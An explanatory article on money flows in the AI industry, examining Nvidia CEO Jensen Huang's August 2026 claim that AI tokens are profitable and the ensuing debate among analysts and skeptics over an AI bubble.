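# Jensen Huang's claim that AI already pays off, and the 2026 debate over an AI bubble

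## How does money move through the AI industry?

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is a chain of companies that buy from one another. Businesses and individuals pay for AI services, the companies that build AI models pay for computing power, and the companies that own the computing power pay for chips and data centers. Spending on chips and data centers has grown so large that investors and economists disagree about whether companies will ever earn the money back. On 26 August 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that AI already does useful work at a profit. Judging his claim requires knowing who pays whom and what accountants mean by profit.

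### The layers

Suppose an insurer pays for an AI service that sorts its claims. The money goes to a frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that builds the most capable AI models, sometimes through a software company that resells the lab's model inside its own product. The lab rents most of its compute (computing power, and the chips and data centers that supply it) from a cloud company. The largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. The cloud company buys its chips mostly from Nvidia, which records the sale as revenue.

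In the quarter that Nvidia reported in August, hyperscalers bought $49 billion of its data center products, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Neoclouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought another $40 billion. Nvidia in turn buys memory chips from three main suppliers, and it warned on the same call that higher memory prices would reduce its margins. Huang said a data center costs about $60 billion for each gigawatt of electrical power it can draw, including about $40 billion for Nvidia's newest products.

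Each layer of the AI industry earns revenue from what the next layer spends. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, based on accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Adding up the "AI revenue" of every company in the chain therefore counts some of the same money more than once.

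A good part of the money therefore comes from investors rather than customers, because a lab that spends more than it earns raises the difference from them. The cloud company's accounts look the same either way. Venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, according to Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, and companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on compute. Much of it goes to chip purchases or cloud rental (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business*). Nvidia also finances some of its own customers.

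These layers overlap. Google owns a lab, DeepMind, and Amazon designs its own AI chips to rely less on outside suppliers, as TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes. Some of the money therefore never reaches Nvidia. Cloud companies also sell the products of the labs they supply. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which describes the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

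### The terms

Labs usually charge by the token, the small unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces. They use compute for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Inference costs rise and fall with use, while a lab pays for training before the new model has earned anything. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human prompting. Agents affect labs' finances because they use so many tokens. Huang estimated in August that an agent needs 15 to 100 times the compute of a person using a model directly.

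Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Companies spread an asset's cost over the years they expect it to be useful, subtracting part of it from profit each year. This yearly charge is called depreciation. If the chips wear out or become outdated sooner than a company assumed, its earlier reported profits were too high.

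In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8%, or about $86.6 billion. Operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, took $9.2 billion of that. This left an operating profit, before interest and tax, of $77.5 billion after rounding, or 67 cents on each dollar of sales. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that US securities regulators are looking into Nvidia's accounting, though the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. The news came in the same month that Huang resigned and the Nvidia board reinstated him.

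An AI lab can show a loss or a profit depending on the measure used. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion. Nolan reports that it had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss was a $72.4 billion non-cash charge for the increased value of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. The adjusted figure leaves out non-cash charitable gifts and, more questionably, the shares that Anthropic gives its staff as pay, which are a real cost to the other owners because they shrink those owners' stakes.

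Free cash flow is cash from running the business minus capital expenditure. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculates that Anthropic's was about $3.45 billion in the same half-year, based on $3.93 billion of cash from operations less $482 million of capital expenditure. Capital expenditure was small for a company that depends so heavily on data centers because Anthropic has mostly rented them, which puts the expenditure on other companies' books.

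Return on invested capital is a company's yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested to earn it. It is a rate, whereas the payback period is the time an investment takes to earn back its cost in cash. Huang mixed the two on the August call when he said he had heard that "return on investment capital is now less than a year."

Annualized revenue and backlog can both include money that a company has not received. Annualized revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calculates that Anthropic was taking in about $5.4 billion a month when its annualized revenue was put at $65 billion. The company had not earned $65 billion in any year. Backlog is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the seller has not yet earned. Kress put the cloud industry's backlog above $2 trillion. For customers, these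 contracts are future bills. Anthropic's prospectus lists seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total. Tully notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, even if it doesn't need the capacity.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. They put each company in a different position, so that the terms can be seen at work.

An insurer pays a lab $100 a year for an agent that sorts claims, and saves $130 a year in staff time. The lab spends $55 on rented compute to answer the insurer's requests, $35 on rented compute to train its next model, and $30 on salaries, sales and everything else. These costs total $120, and the lab's investors cover the $20 shortfall.

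The cloud company receives the lab's $90. To serve the lab, it first had to spend $360: $240 on chips, which it expects to last five years, and $120 on a building and power equipment, which it expects to last fifteen. Depreciation is therefore $48 plus $8, or $56 a year. Electricity, staff and upkeep cost another $29, which leaves $5 of the $90.

The chipmaker sold the chips for $240. They cost $60 to make, and research and overheads cost another $20, so the company earned $160, all in the year of the sale.

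| Company | Takes in | Costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $100 a year | $55 inference, $35 training, $30 other | Loss of $20 a year |
| Cloud company | $90 a year | $56 depreciation, $29 running costs | Profit of $5 a year |
| Chipmaker | $240 once | $60 manufacturing, $20 other | Profit of $160 once |

The chipmaker's profit, spread over the chips' five-year life, is $32 a year. So for every dollar the insurer pays, the chipmaker has earned 32 cents, the cloud company earns 5 cents and the lab loses 20 cents.

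The chipmaker's margins in this example match Nvidia's real ones. The cloud company's thin profit is invented, and Huang said on the August call that the margins of companies renting out Nvidia's chips "are fantastic." The lab loses money, as OpenAI did in 2025, but Anthropic has had positive cash flow.

The cloud company pays for its chips before the lab has rented them or the insurer has paid for anything. A chipmaker's profit is therefore good evidence that cloud companies expect to earn money from AI, but much weaker evidence that they will.

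### Four meanings of "pays off"

People who say that AI pays off may mean any of four things, and in the example the four come apart.

They may mean that the customer gains, as the insurer does when it spends $100 and saves $130. This sense is the closest to "AI is useful," and it can hold even if every seller loses money. If the lab charges less than its full costs, its investors are in effect paying for part of the insurer's savings, and the gain may shrink or disappear once the lab raises its price.

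People who say AI is profitable may mean that a token sells for more than it costs to run. If a lab collects $100 for work that takes $55 of compute, each extra customer brings in more money than it costs to serve, so growth improves the lab's finances. Outsiders can rarely observe this margin. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, but the research firm Sacra notes that this spending covers more than serving customers' requests, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

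They may mean that the company makes a profit. The lab does not, because training and salaries cost more than the $45 it clears on inference. One can argue that training is an investment in next year's product and should not count against this year's sales. This is somewhat persuasive for a lab that could stop training and keep its customers. It is much less persuasive for a lab whose customers would leave for a rival's newer model, since that lab must pay for training every year to keep them.

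Or they may mean that the business recovers the capital invested in it. By this measure the cloud company does poorly, even though it reports a profit every year. It collects $61 a year in cash after running costs, so it needs almost six years to recover its $360, and it has to replace the chips before then. If tax takes a fifth of profit, the company earns $4 a year on the $360. That is a return on invested capital of about 1%, probably less than the interest it would pay to borrow the money. If the lab fails after three years and no other tenant appears, the cloud company will have collected $183 of the $360. The lab's own investors will get their money back only if the lab later earns a profit, or if somebody else buys their shares in the belief that it will.

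Evidence that AI pays off in one sense does not show that it pays off in the others. Customers can report in a survey that they are satisfied even if a data center never earns back its cost, and a lab can post a net loss without selling tokens below cost.

### What counts as a bubble

A bubble exists when prices or investment are far above what later earnings can justify and stay there because people expect further rises. The benchmark is the present value of the cash an asset will eventually pay its owner, with distant or risky cash counting for less. A high price alone doesn't establish a bubble, since large future earnings would justify it. Because those earnings are still unknown during a boom, both calling it a bubble and denying that it is one are forecasts.

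In a classic bubble, according to EconoFact, investors' hopes that prices will rise draw in more funding. EconoFact adds that many earlier waves of innovation went through a bust even when the technology became a foundation of the economy. The word "bubble" therefore describes prices and spending, and does not imply that the product is worthless.

The word "bubble" covers two problems that need separate tests. One is high share prices. An investor who paid $400 for the cloud business in the invented example would be paying 100 times its yearly profit after tax, and would need that profit to grow enormously. The price could be too high even if every chip in the data center were in use. If it fell, shareholders would lose money, but the data center would keep running. Prices can also be too high in one part of the market and reasonable in another. One contributor to a discussion in INSEAD Knowledge,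 for example, sees the bubble less in listed companies than in AI start-ups that have not yet sold shares to the public.

The other problem is overbuilding, which means building more capacity than customers will pay enough to use. If the same cloud company built a second data center for $360 and nobody rented it, the company would lose that money even if its share price were modest. Whether a company has overbuilt depends on how much customers use the equipment and pay in rent over its life, and the stock market is a poor guide to either.

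High prices can cause overbuilding by making capital cheap. An article published by Definable describes how firms that can present themselves as AI companies raise money cheaply while a bubble is growing, then lead investment in the real economy. Construction adds to economic growth while it continues, but the finished buildings later produce less than their backers promised.

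## What did Huang claim in August 2026?

Huang made his claim twice on 26 August 2026, in a written statement with Nvidia's quarterly results and in more detail on a call with analysts that afternoon. The exact words matter because he made several different claims in a few sentences, and he had been making some of them for two years.

### The results and the forecast

Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to 26 July, up 106% from a year earlier. Data center products brought in $89.0 billion of that, up 117%. Operating profit was $63.7 billion. Net income was $59.7 billion, helped by $7.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its shares in other companies.

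Nvidia took in less cash than these figures suggest. Free cash flow fell from $48.6 billion in the previous quarter to $21.3 billion, mainly because customers' unpaid bills grew by $22.3 billion. Companies usually count a sale as revenue when they deliver the goods, even if the customer pays months later. Kress said on the company's call that some large, creditworthy customers had longer than usual to pay, so the delay is only weak evidence of trouble.

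Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, give or take 2%. *Nvidia doubles quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (Gerut, 2026) mistakenly gave this figure as $91 billion, which was Nvidia's May forecast for the quarter that had just ended. Revenue in the new quarter came to about $116 billion, including nearly $20 billion from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI systems, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

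Nvidia also forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, roughly the calendar year 2027. Analysts had expected 44%, Gerut reports. Huang said the company had never before given a forecast a year ahead. Kress said that customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling, but that limited supply was holding Nvidia back and would continue to do so at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

The 70% measures revenue, and some of it will come from higher prices. Nvidia had price increases due to take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, suggested on the call that these increases explained part of the new forecast. Rasgon put the forecast at roughly $200 billion above Nvidia's earlier outlook. Huang talked about the breadth of demand and gave no breakdown. The doubling is less certain still, because it depends on what customers say they will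 want, and during a shortage buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need to secure a larger share.

### The statement

In the press release, Huang said of AI: "Its tokens are productive and profitable. Now, compute is revenue." He added that a single lab had driven data center construction a year earlier, but that several frontier labs, many start-ups and the makers of open models (which anyone can download and run) were now driving it.

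Huang gave the fuller version of his claim while answering a question about something else. Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked him what would happen to demand if labs achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI loosely means AI that matches people at most mental work, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. Reitzes mentioned that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year.

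Huang first said that demand would rise further. Until recently, people had started most AI tasks, but he believed that in the past month agents had begun to start more of them than people did. Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and he expected it to have 400,000 agents, or even 4 million, working continuously in the background. He said that agents already improve themselves in a rough way, because after each task they update a file of instructions for the next one. He also said that one could say AGI had already arrived for many tasks, but he dismissed such milestones as "kind of senseless at this point."

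Huang said the important thing for the industry was that AI now does productive and useful work and generates profitable tokens. He added that "if we had more compute, we could generate more profitable tokens," which would mean more profit for all of the services.

Earlier on the call, Huang had said that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model, because it works through many turns and the models themselves have grown. A higher multiple means more sales for Nvidia but higher costs for the customer. An agent that uses 100 times the compute therefore has to do work worth far more than a chatbot's answer, unless the price of compute falls by the same factor.

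Huang made his boldest remark at the very end, when Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo asked whether Nvidia's revenue from each gigawatt of data center capacity would keep climbing. It had risen from $18 billion to $25 billion, then $40 billion, over three generations of products. Huang said it would keep rising and that customers were happy to invest because they recovered their money so fast. He had heard "the other day" that capital came back in less than a year, on data centers costing $50 billion. He didn't say who had told him, which company it concerned or how anyone had calculated it.

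### Five propositions

The claim divides into five propositions, which need different evidence.

| Proposition | What would have to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does useful work | Customers gain more from AI than they pay for it | Customers who measure the results find little or no gain |
| Tokens are profitable | A token sells for more than it costs to produce | Sellers charge less than the cost of running the model |
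| More compute brings more profit | Added capacity finds buyers at prices above its full cost | Prices fall or chips stand idle as capacity grows |
| Capital comes back within a year | A data center's first year of cash, after running costs, covers what it cost to build | Operators' accounts imply a payback of several years |
| No future milestone is needed | AI at its present level, used more widely, would repay the spending | Spending plans work only if AI becomes much more capable |

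Nvidia's executives mostly cited adoption as evidence that AI does useful work. Kress named trading firms and drug companies that use or are building AI systems, and said that nearly 20 AI start-ups had passed $1 billion of annualized revenue, up from 13 in the fourth quarter of the previous year. Customers' willingness to pay is evidence of value, but companies also buy things that later disappoint them. Nvidia is a customer too, and expected its operating expenses to grow by a little over 50% in the fiscal year, partly because its staff were using more AI tools. Kress said the tools had made its engineers more productive but did not say by how much.

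The phrase "profitable tokens" does not specify who makes the profit. In August, Huang applied it to the frontier labs, and he described the companies that rent out Nvidia's chips in much the same terms. Like the invented lab above, a lab can make a profit on its tokens without being profitable overall.

The third proposition matters most to anyone deciding whether to build another data center, and existing profits do not settle it. Kress said that cloud providers were using all of their Nvidia chips. While capacity is that scarce, a lab that gets more of it can serve customers it would otherwise turn away, which supports Huang's claim for now. She also pointed out that hyperscalers' revenue growth had sped up and their margins had widened as new chips came online. This is some evidence for the claim, but hyperscalers also sell advertising, ordinary cloud services and much else, which may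 explain part of the improvement.

What is true for one lab may also not be true for all of them together. If every lab doubles its capacity, they may have to cut prices to fill it, and each could earn less than before. Nvidia expected the shortage to last until at least January 2028, but data centers that open in 2027 will have to earn money for years after that.

Payback within a year is by far the most demanding claim, and it fits poorly with Kress's account of how data centers raise money. She said lenders typically want a long-term customer for the capacity before they finance a data center, and that Nvidia had begun guaranteeing a minimum revenue on part of some sites to reassure them. If data centers routinely earned back their cost within a year, it is hard to see why so many lenders would want a guarantee, although they may simply be wary of young companies.

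The claim that the spending needs no further advance in AI is an inference from Huang's dismissal of AGI, not something he said outright. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* (2026) presented his remarks that way. On a modest reading, he meant that the AI of August 2026 earned enough to justify the compute it was using. A bolder reading would also cover compute that nobody had yet built, including whatever the hyperscalers buy with the $1.3 trillion that Kress expected them to spend in 2027. Huang expected demand to grow because companies would eventually run millions of agents around the clock. Companies would have to trust those agents enough to leave them running, which may require better models, though not AGI.

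### Earlier versions of the claim

Huang had already claimed immediate returns in August 2024, on different grounds. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was then $30 billion, and analysts asked whether its customers could sustain their spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in *AI is changing the world* that Huang talked for eight minutes and "danced around the question." Matt Ramsay of TD Cowen then asked again, separating customers who would spend whatever it took to approach AGI from those who wanted a return. Huang replied that people investing in Nvidia's systems were "getting returns on it right away" (*NVDA Q2 2025 Earnings Call*).

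He gave three reasons. Nvidia's chips did ordinary data processing more cheaply than conventional processors. Cloud companies could immediately rent out any AI chips they installed, because so many start-ups wanted them. Internet companies could use AI to improve their advertising, recommendations and search. None of this required anyone to sell the output of an AI model at a profit. Earlier on the call, Huang had said that AI start-ups spent the vast majority of their invested capital on infrastructure, so investors were funding much of the rent.

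In 2024 he also expected much of AI's value to come later. He believed larger models would eventually reach "a level of extraordinary usefulness," and Nvidia (2024) quoted him saying, "Generative AI will revolutionize every industry."

By November 2025 investors were worrying about a bubble, and Huang raised the subject himself. "From our vantage point, we see something very different," he said on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). He argued that computing was going through three changes at once. Companies were moving ordinary software from general-purpose processors to chips like Nvidia's, generative AI was replacing older methods in search and advertising, and agents and robots were creating new products. He cited Meta as an example of the second change, because it had reported that a new AI model raised ad conversions on Instagram by more than 5%. He said customers could pay for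 the first two changes out of their own cash flow. The profits of AI labs played almost no part in his argument, although Kress mentioned that OpenAI had described its gross margins as healthy.

Token profits became central to Huang's argument in February 2026. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that cloud companies' capital expenditure was close to $700 billion for the year and was squeezing some of their cash flows. Huang answered, on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that "compute equals revenues," because a company needs compute to produce tokens and tokens to increase its revenue. He was already saying that tokens were profitable for the cloud companies. He dated the change to the previous two or three months, when, he said, the world had noticed how useful agents were, especially for programming.

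Later on that call Huang set out the reasoning behind the slogan. A data center can draw only so much electrical power, so its revenue depends on how many tokens it gets from that power and what they sell for:

revenue = energy used × tokens per unit of energy × price per token

A more efficient chip raises the middle term, but revenue rises proportionally only if the extra tokens sell at the old price. The equation also excludes costs, so it does not measure the data center's profit.

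In May, Huang extended his claim from revenue to profit, saying on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), "It is very clear compute is revenues, compute is profit." But figures Nvidia gave on that call suggest that the price of a token will fall. Kress said that Vera Rubin would produce up to 35 times as many tokens as the previous generation and up to 10 times as much revenue. If both figures describe the same data center, revenue per token would drop by about 70%. The data center would still earn far more if customers wanted 35 times as many tokens.

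Huang closed the May call by saying that AI could now do productive and valuable work, that tokens were now profitable, and that compute capacity "is revenue and profits." Most of his August claim was therefore at least three months old. In August he dismissed AGI and claimed a payback of less than a year, neither of which he had done on the earlier 2026 calls.

Huang's argument changed more than his conclusion between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 and 2025 he relied largely on cheaper computing and better advertising, which could benefit Nvidia's biggest customers even if no AI lab ever made money. By 2026 he relied on labs and cloud companies selling tokens at a profit. This argument is riskier, because it fails if those sales do not cover their costs, but it is also easier to check now that Anthropic has published accounts. Huang had some reason to change his argument, since by his estimate Anthropic's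 revenue had grown about tenfold in the year to February 2026. But he had told investors in 2024, before that growth, that spending on Nvidia's chips was already paying off, so his repeating the claim in August 2026 is weak evidence that AI had only just become profitable.

Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. Data centers supplied more than 90% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter, and customers who believe that more compute means more profit have a reason to buy more from Nvidia. The company had also invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, whose shares are worth more if investors believe this too.

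The claim may still be right. Nvidia sells to almost every large AI company and sees their plans years ahead, so Huang probably knew more about demand than any outside analyst. He was in a weaker position to know what those customers earned. He had heard that the payback took less than a year, but didn't have that figure in Nvidia's own books, as he did the $96.2 billion.

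## How did analysts, investors and skeptics respond?

Most people who responded to Huang in August focused on Nvidia's sales forecast. Few addressed his claim that AI companies make a profit on their tokens, and the skeptics who answered him argued mainly about who was paying for Nvidia's chips. In the autumn, more investors began to ask whether the buyers of those chips would ever earn their money back. In November, Huang resigned and returned within eleven days, which makes that month's share prices hard to interpret.

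### August: praise for a forecast

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading on 26 August and were up 7% the next morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles its revenue as demand for AI chips accelerate* (2026). Before the results, the shares had gained only 13% since the start of the year, slightly more than the Nasdaq, even though Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in twelve months. The shares' much slower growth suggests that investors doubted the sales would last.

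The year-ahead forecast eased that doubt. In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, the S&P Global unit that compiles analysts' estimates, said the 70% figure "wowed the market." She also found Nvidia's margins reassuring. The company forecast a gross margin of 74% for the next quarter, down from 75% but above the 72.6% investors had expected. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, thought Nvidia had probably protected itself against rising memory prices by signing long-term contracts early. These are good reasons to think well of Nvidia, but they concern its own sales and costs, not its customers' profits.

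Dan Ives, a partner at Yorkville Ives who has long been optimistic about AI shares, came closer to endorsing Huang's claim. He called the results "a masterpiece quarter" and told Estrada that they showed "monetization is happening quicker than expected." But these were Nvidia's results, which show how much its customers spend rather than whether that spending pays off. Ives also conceded that the problem of debt and rising bond yields "is not going away."

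The research firm Morningstar raised its fair value estimate for Nvidia, which is what its analysts think a share is worth based on likely future earnings, from $280 to $310. The analysts wrote in *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* that they were "amazed" that demand was still accelerating. They expected even the 70% forecast to prove too low, and thought the shares were cheap because investors were skeptical about future AI spending. They had previously expected revenue of about $570 billion in fiscal 2028, and the new forecast implied nearly $700 billion.

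The revenue outlook for 2027 rose by more than a fifth, while the fair value rose by 11%. Lower margins probably explain some of the gap, and a very good 2027 adds less to a company's value if spending falls afterwards. Morningstar includes that possibility in its summary of the case against Nvidia, where it says that revenue and uses for AI are less certain than the spending on it, and that doubts about the return could lead companies to cut back. The upgrade therefore depends on customers continuing to spend, and Morningstar did not need to establish that they were making money.

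Two analysts at research firms were more guarded. Jacob Bourne of eMarketer told SiliconANGLE that extraordinary growth can still disappoint investors who are looking harder at AI spending and how companies finance it. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research saw no real weakness in Nvidia's business but thought some investors might wonder how long it could keep financing the companies around it.

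### What analysts asked on the call

Eight analysts questioned Nvidia's executives on the August call. Some pressed them on the assumptions behind Nvidia's growth, but none asked Huang how he knew that tokens were profitable. Nobody had a chance to question his remark about payback within a year, because he made it in the last answer of the call.

Vivek Arya of Bank of America added up the commitments and guarantees in Nvidia's accounts and got about $500 billion over several years. He asked whether more would follow and how much cash they would require in fiscal 2028. Kress replied that the commitments to suppliers were essential for building the next products and fell mostly in the first three years. She gave no cash figure for fiscal 2028.

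Arya also asked why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. Days earlier, OpenAI had talked about a chip called Jalapeño, which it said was better than Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Huang answered that many such chips only do inference for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work in any cloud. He said his one regret about the investments was "that I didn't invest more and sooner."

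If compute is revenue, as Huang says, AI labs have every reason to get it as cheaply as they can, including by using their own chips. Huang could then be entirely right that AI pays off, and Nvidia's shareholders could still be disappointed.

Timothy Arcuri of UBS raised the opposite possibility, that Nvidia would do well and the labs would not. He said many investors saw open models as bad for the growth of the frontier labs, which were driving much of the demand. Huang replied that nearly all open models ran on Nvidia's chips and that he was happy for any model to succeed. That answer is less reassuring for investors in the labs than for Nvidia's shareholders, because a free model that does the same work would push down the price a lab can charge for a token. Huang said only that the labs' margins were "fantastic" and that compute was all that limited them.

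The analysts on the call work for banks and brokers, which earn fees when investors trade and when companies raise money. One of them, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs, asked about supply shortages. Gerut reports that Goldman was one of five firms working with Nvidia to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Banks are supposed to keep their analysts independent of such deals, and Schneider's question was not unusual. Still, few of the people who could question Huang in public worked for firms that would gain from a slowdown.

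### What the skeptics answered

Huang's slogan drew suspicion from the start. When he said in February that compute equals revenues, Gizmodo's *Compute Equals Revenues* said in its headline that Nvidia "needs" the catchphrase to be true. This points to his motive but doesn't address whether the claim is true.

Two weeks before the August call, the writer Ed Zitron mocked Nvidia's plan to help its customers borrow. He wrote that Nvidia would back a quarter of a deal so that customers could buy its chips, and that if this wasn't circular financing, then "if anything it's spherical." He added that the $500 billion Nvidia had announced was in theory several smaller deals under a memorandum of understanding. Doug Kass, an investor who writes market commentary for subscribers, republished the posts in *Several Tweets from Fellow AI Skeptic Ed Zitron* (Kass, 2026). Zitron's objection concerns the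 evidence for demand, not whether a token sells for more than it costs.

Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, disputed the claim more directly in a note he wrote before the results. Nvidia was raising prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory, which Birmingham thought was dangerous "when ROI for AI at the customer level is still unknown," meaning the return businesses get on their spending. Saying that nobody has shown a return is a weaker charge than saying there is none, but it still contradicts Huang, who treated the matter as settled.

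Birmingham's note also describes how investors reacted in July to reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion of capacity for OpenAI. The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt with credit-default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, rose from $40,000 to $82,000 (from 40 to 82 basis points). That price is still low, so investors evidently thought a default had become more likely but remained unlikely. Nvidia's market value also fell by $250 billion. When the guarantee turned out to be about $105 billion, Birmingham wrote, investors took the smaller figure as a sign of weaker demand rather than lower risk.

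Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, replied to Huang on 28 August. He cited the same guarantee in Nvidia's quarterly filing as evidence of circular financing and accused investors of "whistling past the graveyard," according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee as 'Circular Financing'* (2026). Burry had bet against the AI boom in 2025, so he had as much reason as Huang to be biased. The guarantee itself is not in dispute, since Nvidia disclosed it.

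The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, who doesn't share Burry's reputation for pessimism, read the accounts similarly. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13% in one quarter, while its sales to everyone else grew 25%. Tunguz argued that these other buyers need financing, and that Nvidia was providing some of it by waiting longer to be paid. Customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. He put Nvidia's commitments at $581 billion, including $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips. Without those shares, the total is $480 billion, close to Arya's figure.

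Kress says the customers with longer to pay are large and creditworthy. If so, the delay is a routine favor to safe buyers, but if Tunguz is right, some of Nvidia's growth depends on customers who could not otherwise afford its products. The total of unpaid bills doesn't show who is right, because it is the same in both cases. The commitments also include money Nvidia expects to spend on making its own products, not just loans or favors to customers. Gerut reports that $279 billion of them were for supplies and capacity, up from $119 billion.

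### September and October: the cost of borrowing

Nvidia spent part of the autumn answering its critics. In September its board approved another $150 billion for share buybacks, and over the quarter it paid out $28.1 billion in buybacks and dividends, according to Nvidia. Companies often buy back shares when they think the shares are undervalued, but buybacks also support the price, so they are not neutral evidence that the price is too low.

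Around the end of the month, Nvidia showed investors a slide defending how long its chips keep their value. Burry answered by quoting a 1968 book. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Quoted a 1968 Book to Answer Nvidia (NVDA)* puts the shares at about $238 on 5 October, near their highest price in a year, so his criticism had not frightened many shareholders. Burry's larger charge was that big technology companies were hiding $176 billion of depreciation by overstating how long their servers last. In November, Duprey (2026) argued in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that the rents customers still paid for older chips were evidence against Burry's view.

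By mid-October the doubts had spread to companies that borrow heavily to buy chips. Shares of CoreWeave, a neocloud in which Nvidia owns a stake, had fallen sharply, and the cost of insuring its debt had risen sharply. Ma (2026), in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?*, links this to rising interest rates. The war in Iran and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than twenty years, and the US Federal Reserve was raising rates to reduce inflation. Higher rates reduce a data center owner's profit even if customers are satisfied, because the owner pays more interest while collecting the same rent.

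Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at the investment firm Solus Alternative Asset Management, did not think CoreWeave's troubles meant that the boom was ending. He said that over three years investors had repeatedly treated bad news as the end, and each time share prices had gone on to new highs. Ma lists several examples. In early 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that made people wonder whether so much spending was necessary. Later that year Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, one of the largest buyers of compute, admitted that there was an AI bubble.

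Greenhaus's argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know when the boom will end, but not a good reason to think it will last. Investors would live through a series of false alarms in either a sound boom or a bubble that had not yet burst. Ma makes the related point that traders' habit of buying after every scare could itself be a sign of a bubble. Greenhaus expected the riskier projects to lose their funding as rates rose, but did not know whether rates were already high enough for that or would have to rise another quarter or half of a percentage point.

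CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that the company's backlog was more than enough to support its debts. Huang also defended CoreWeave, saying that it needed no financial backstop and that its "cost of capital is actually decreasing." The price of insuring its debt was rising, however, which suggests that lenders would have wanted more interest on a new unsecured loan. CoreWeave's overall cost of capital could still have been falling if it was borrowing more of its money against contracts with strong customers. But Nvidia was both a supplier to CoreWeave and a shareholder, so it had two reasons to want lenders to stay calm.

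The research firm Gartner gave the most specific warning that month. It calculated that the owners of AI data centers need a total of $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It also warned that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. Gartner was asking whether owners would get their capital back over several years, while Huang had said they were getting it back in less than one.

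### November: what fund managers thought

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month. Its November survey ran from the 6th to the 12th and drew 169 participants who together manage $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026).

The survey gives several results as "net" percentages, meaning the share of managers who give one answer minus the share who give the opposite one. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) reports that a record net 38% in the November survey thought companies were investing too much. For example, the result would be net 38% if 50% had said companies were investing too much and 12% had said too little. The share who thought companies were overinvesting was therefore at least 38%, and probably higher.

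The same method applies to shareholdings. A manager is "overweight" in technology if the fund holds more of it than its benchmark does. The net share of managers who were overweight fell from 37% to 12% in a month, the largest fall since June 2006. Many may have sold only enough to bring their holdings back to the benchmark level, so the fall does not mean that managers sold two thirds of their technology shares.

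| Topic | November result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overweight in technology | Net 12% | Net 37% in October |
| Companies are investing too much | Net 38% | The highest on record |
| Companies should raise capital spending | 16% | The lowest since May 2020 |
| An AI bubble is the biggest tail risk | 34% | 23% in October |
| Likeliest source of a credit crisis | Hyperscalers' bonds, 38% | Private credit, 30% |
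| Cash held by funds | 3.6% of assets | 3.9% previously |

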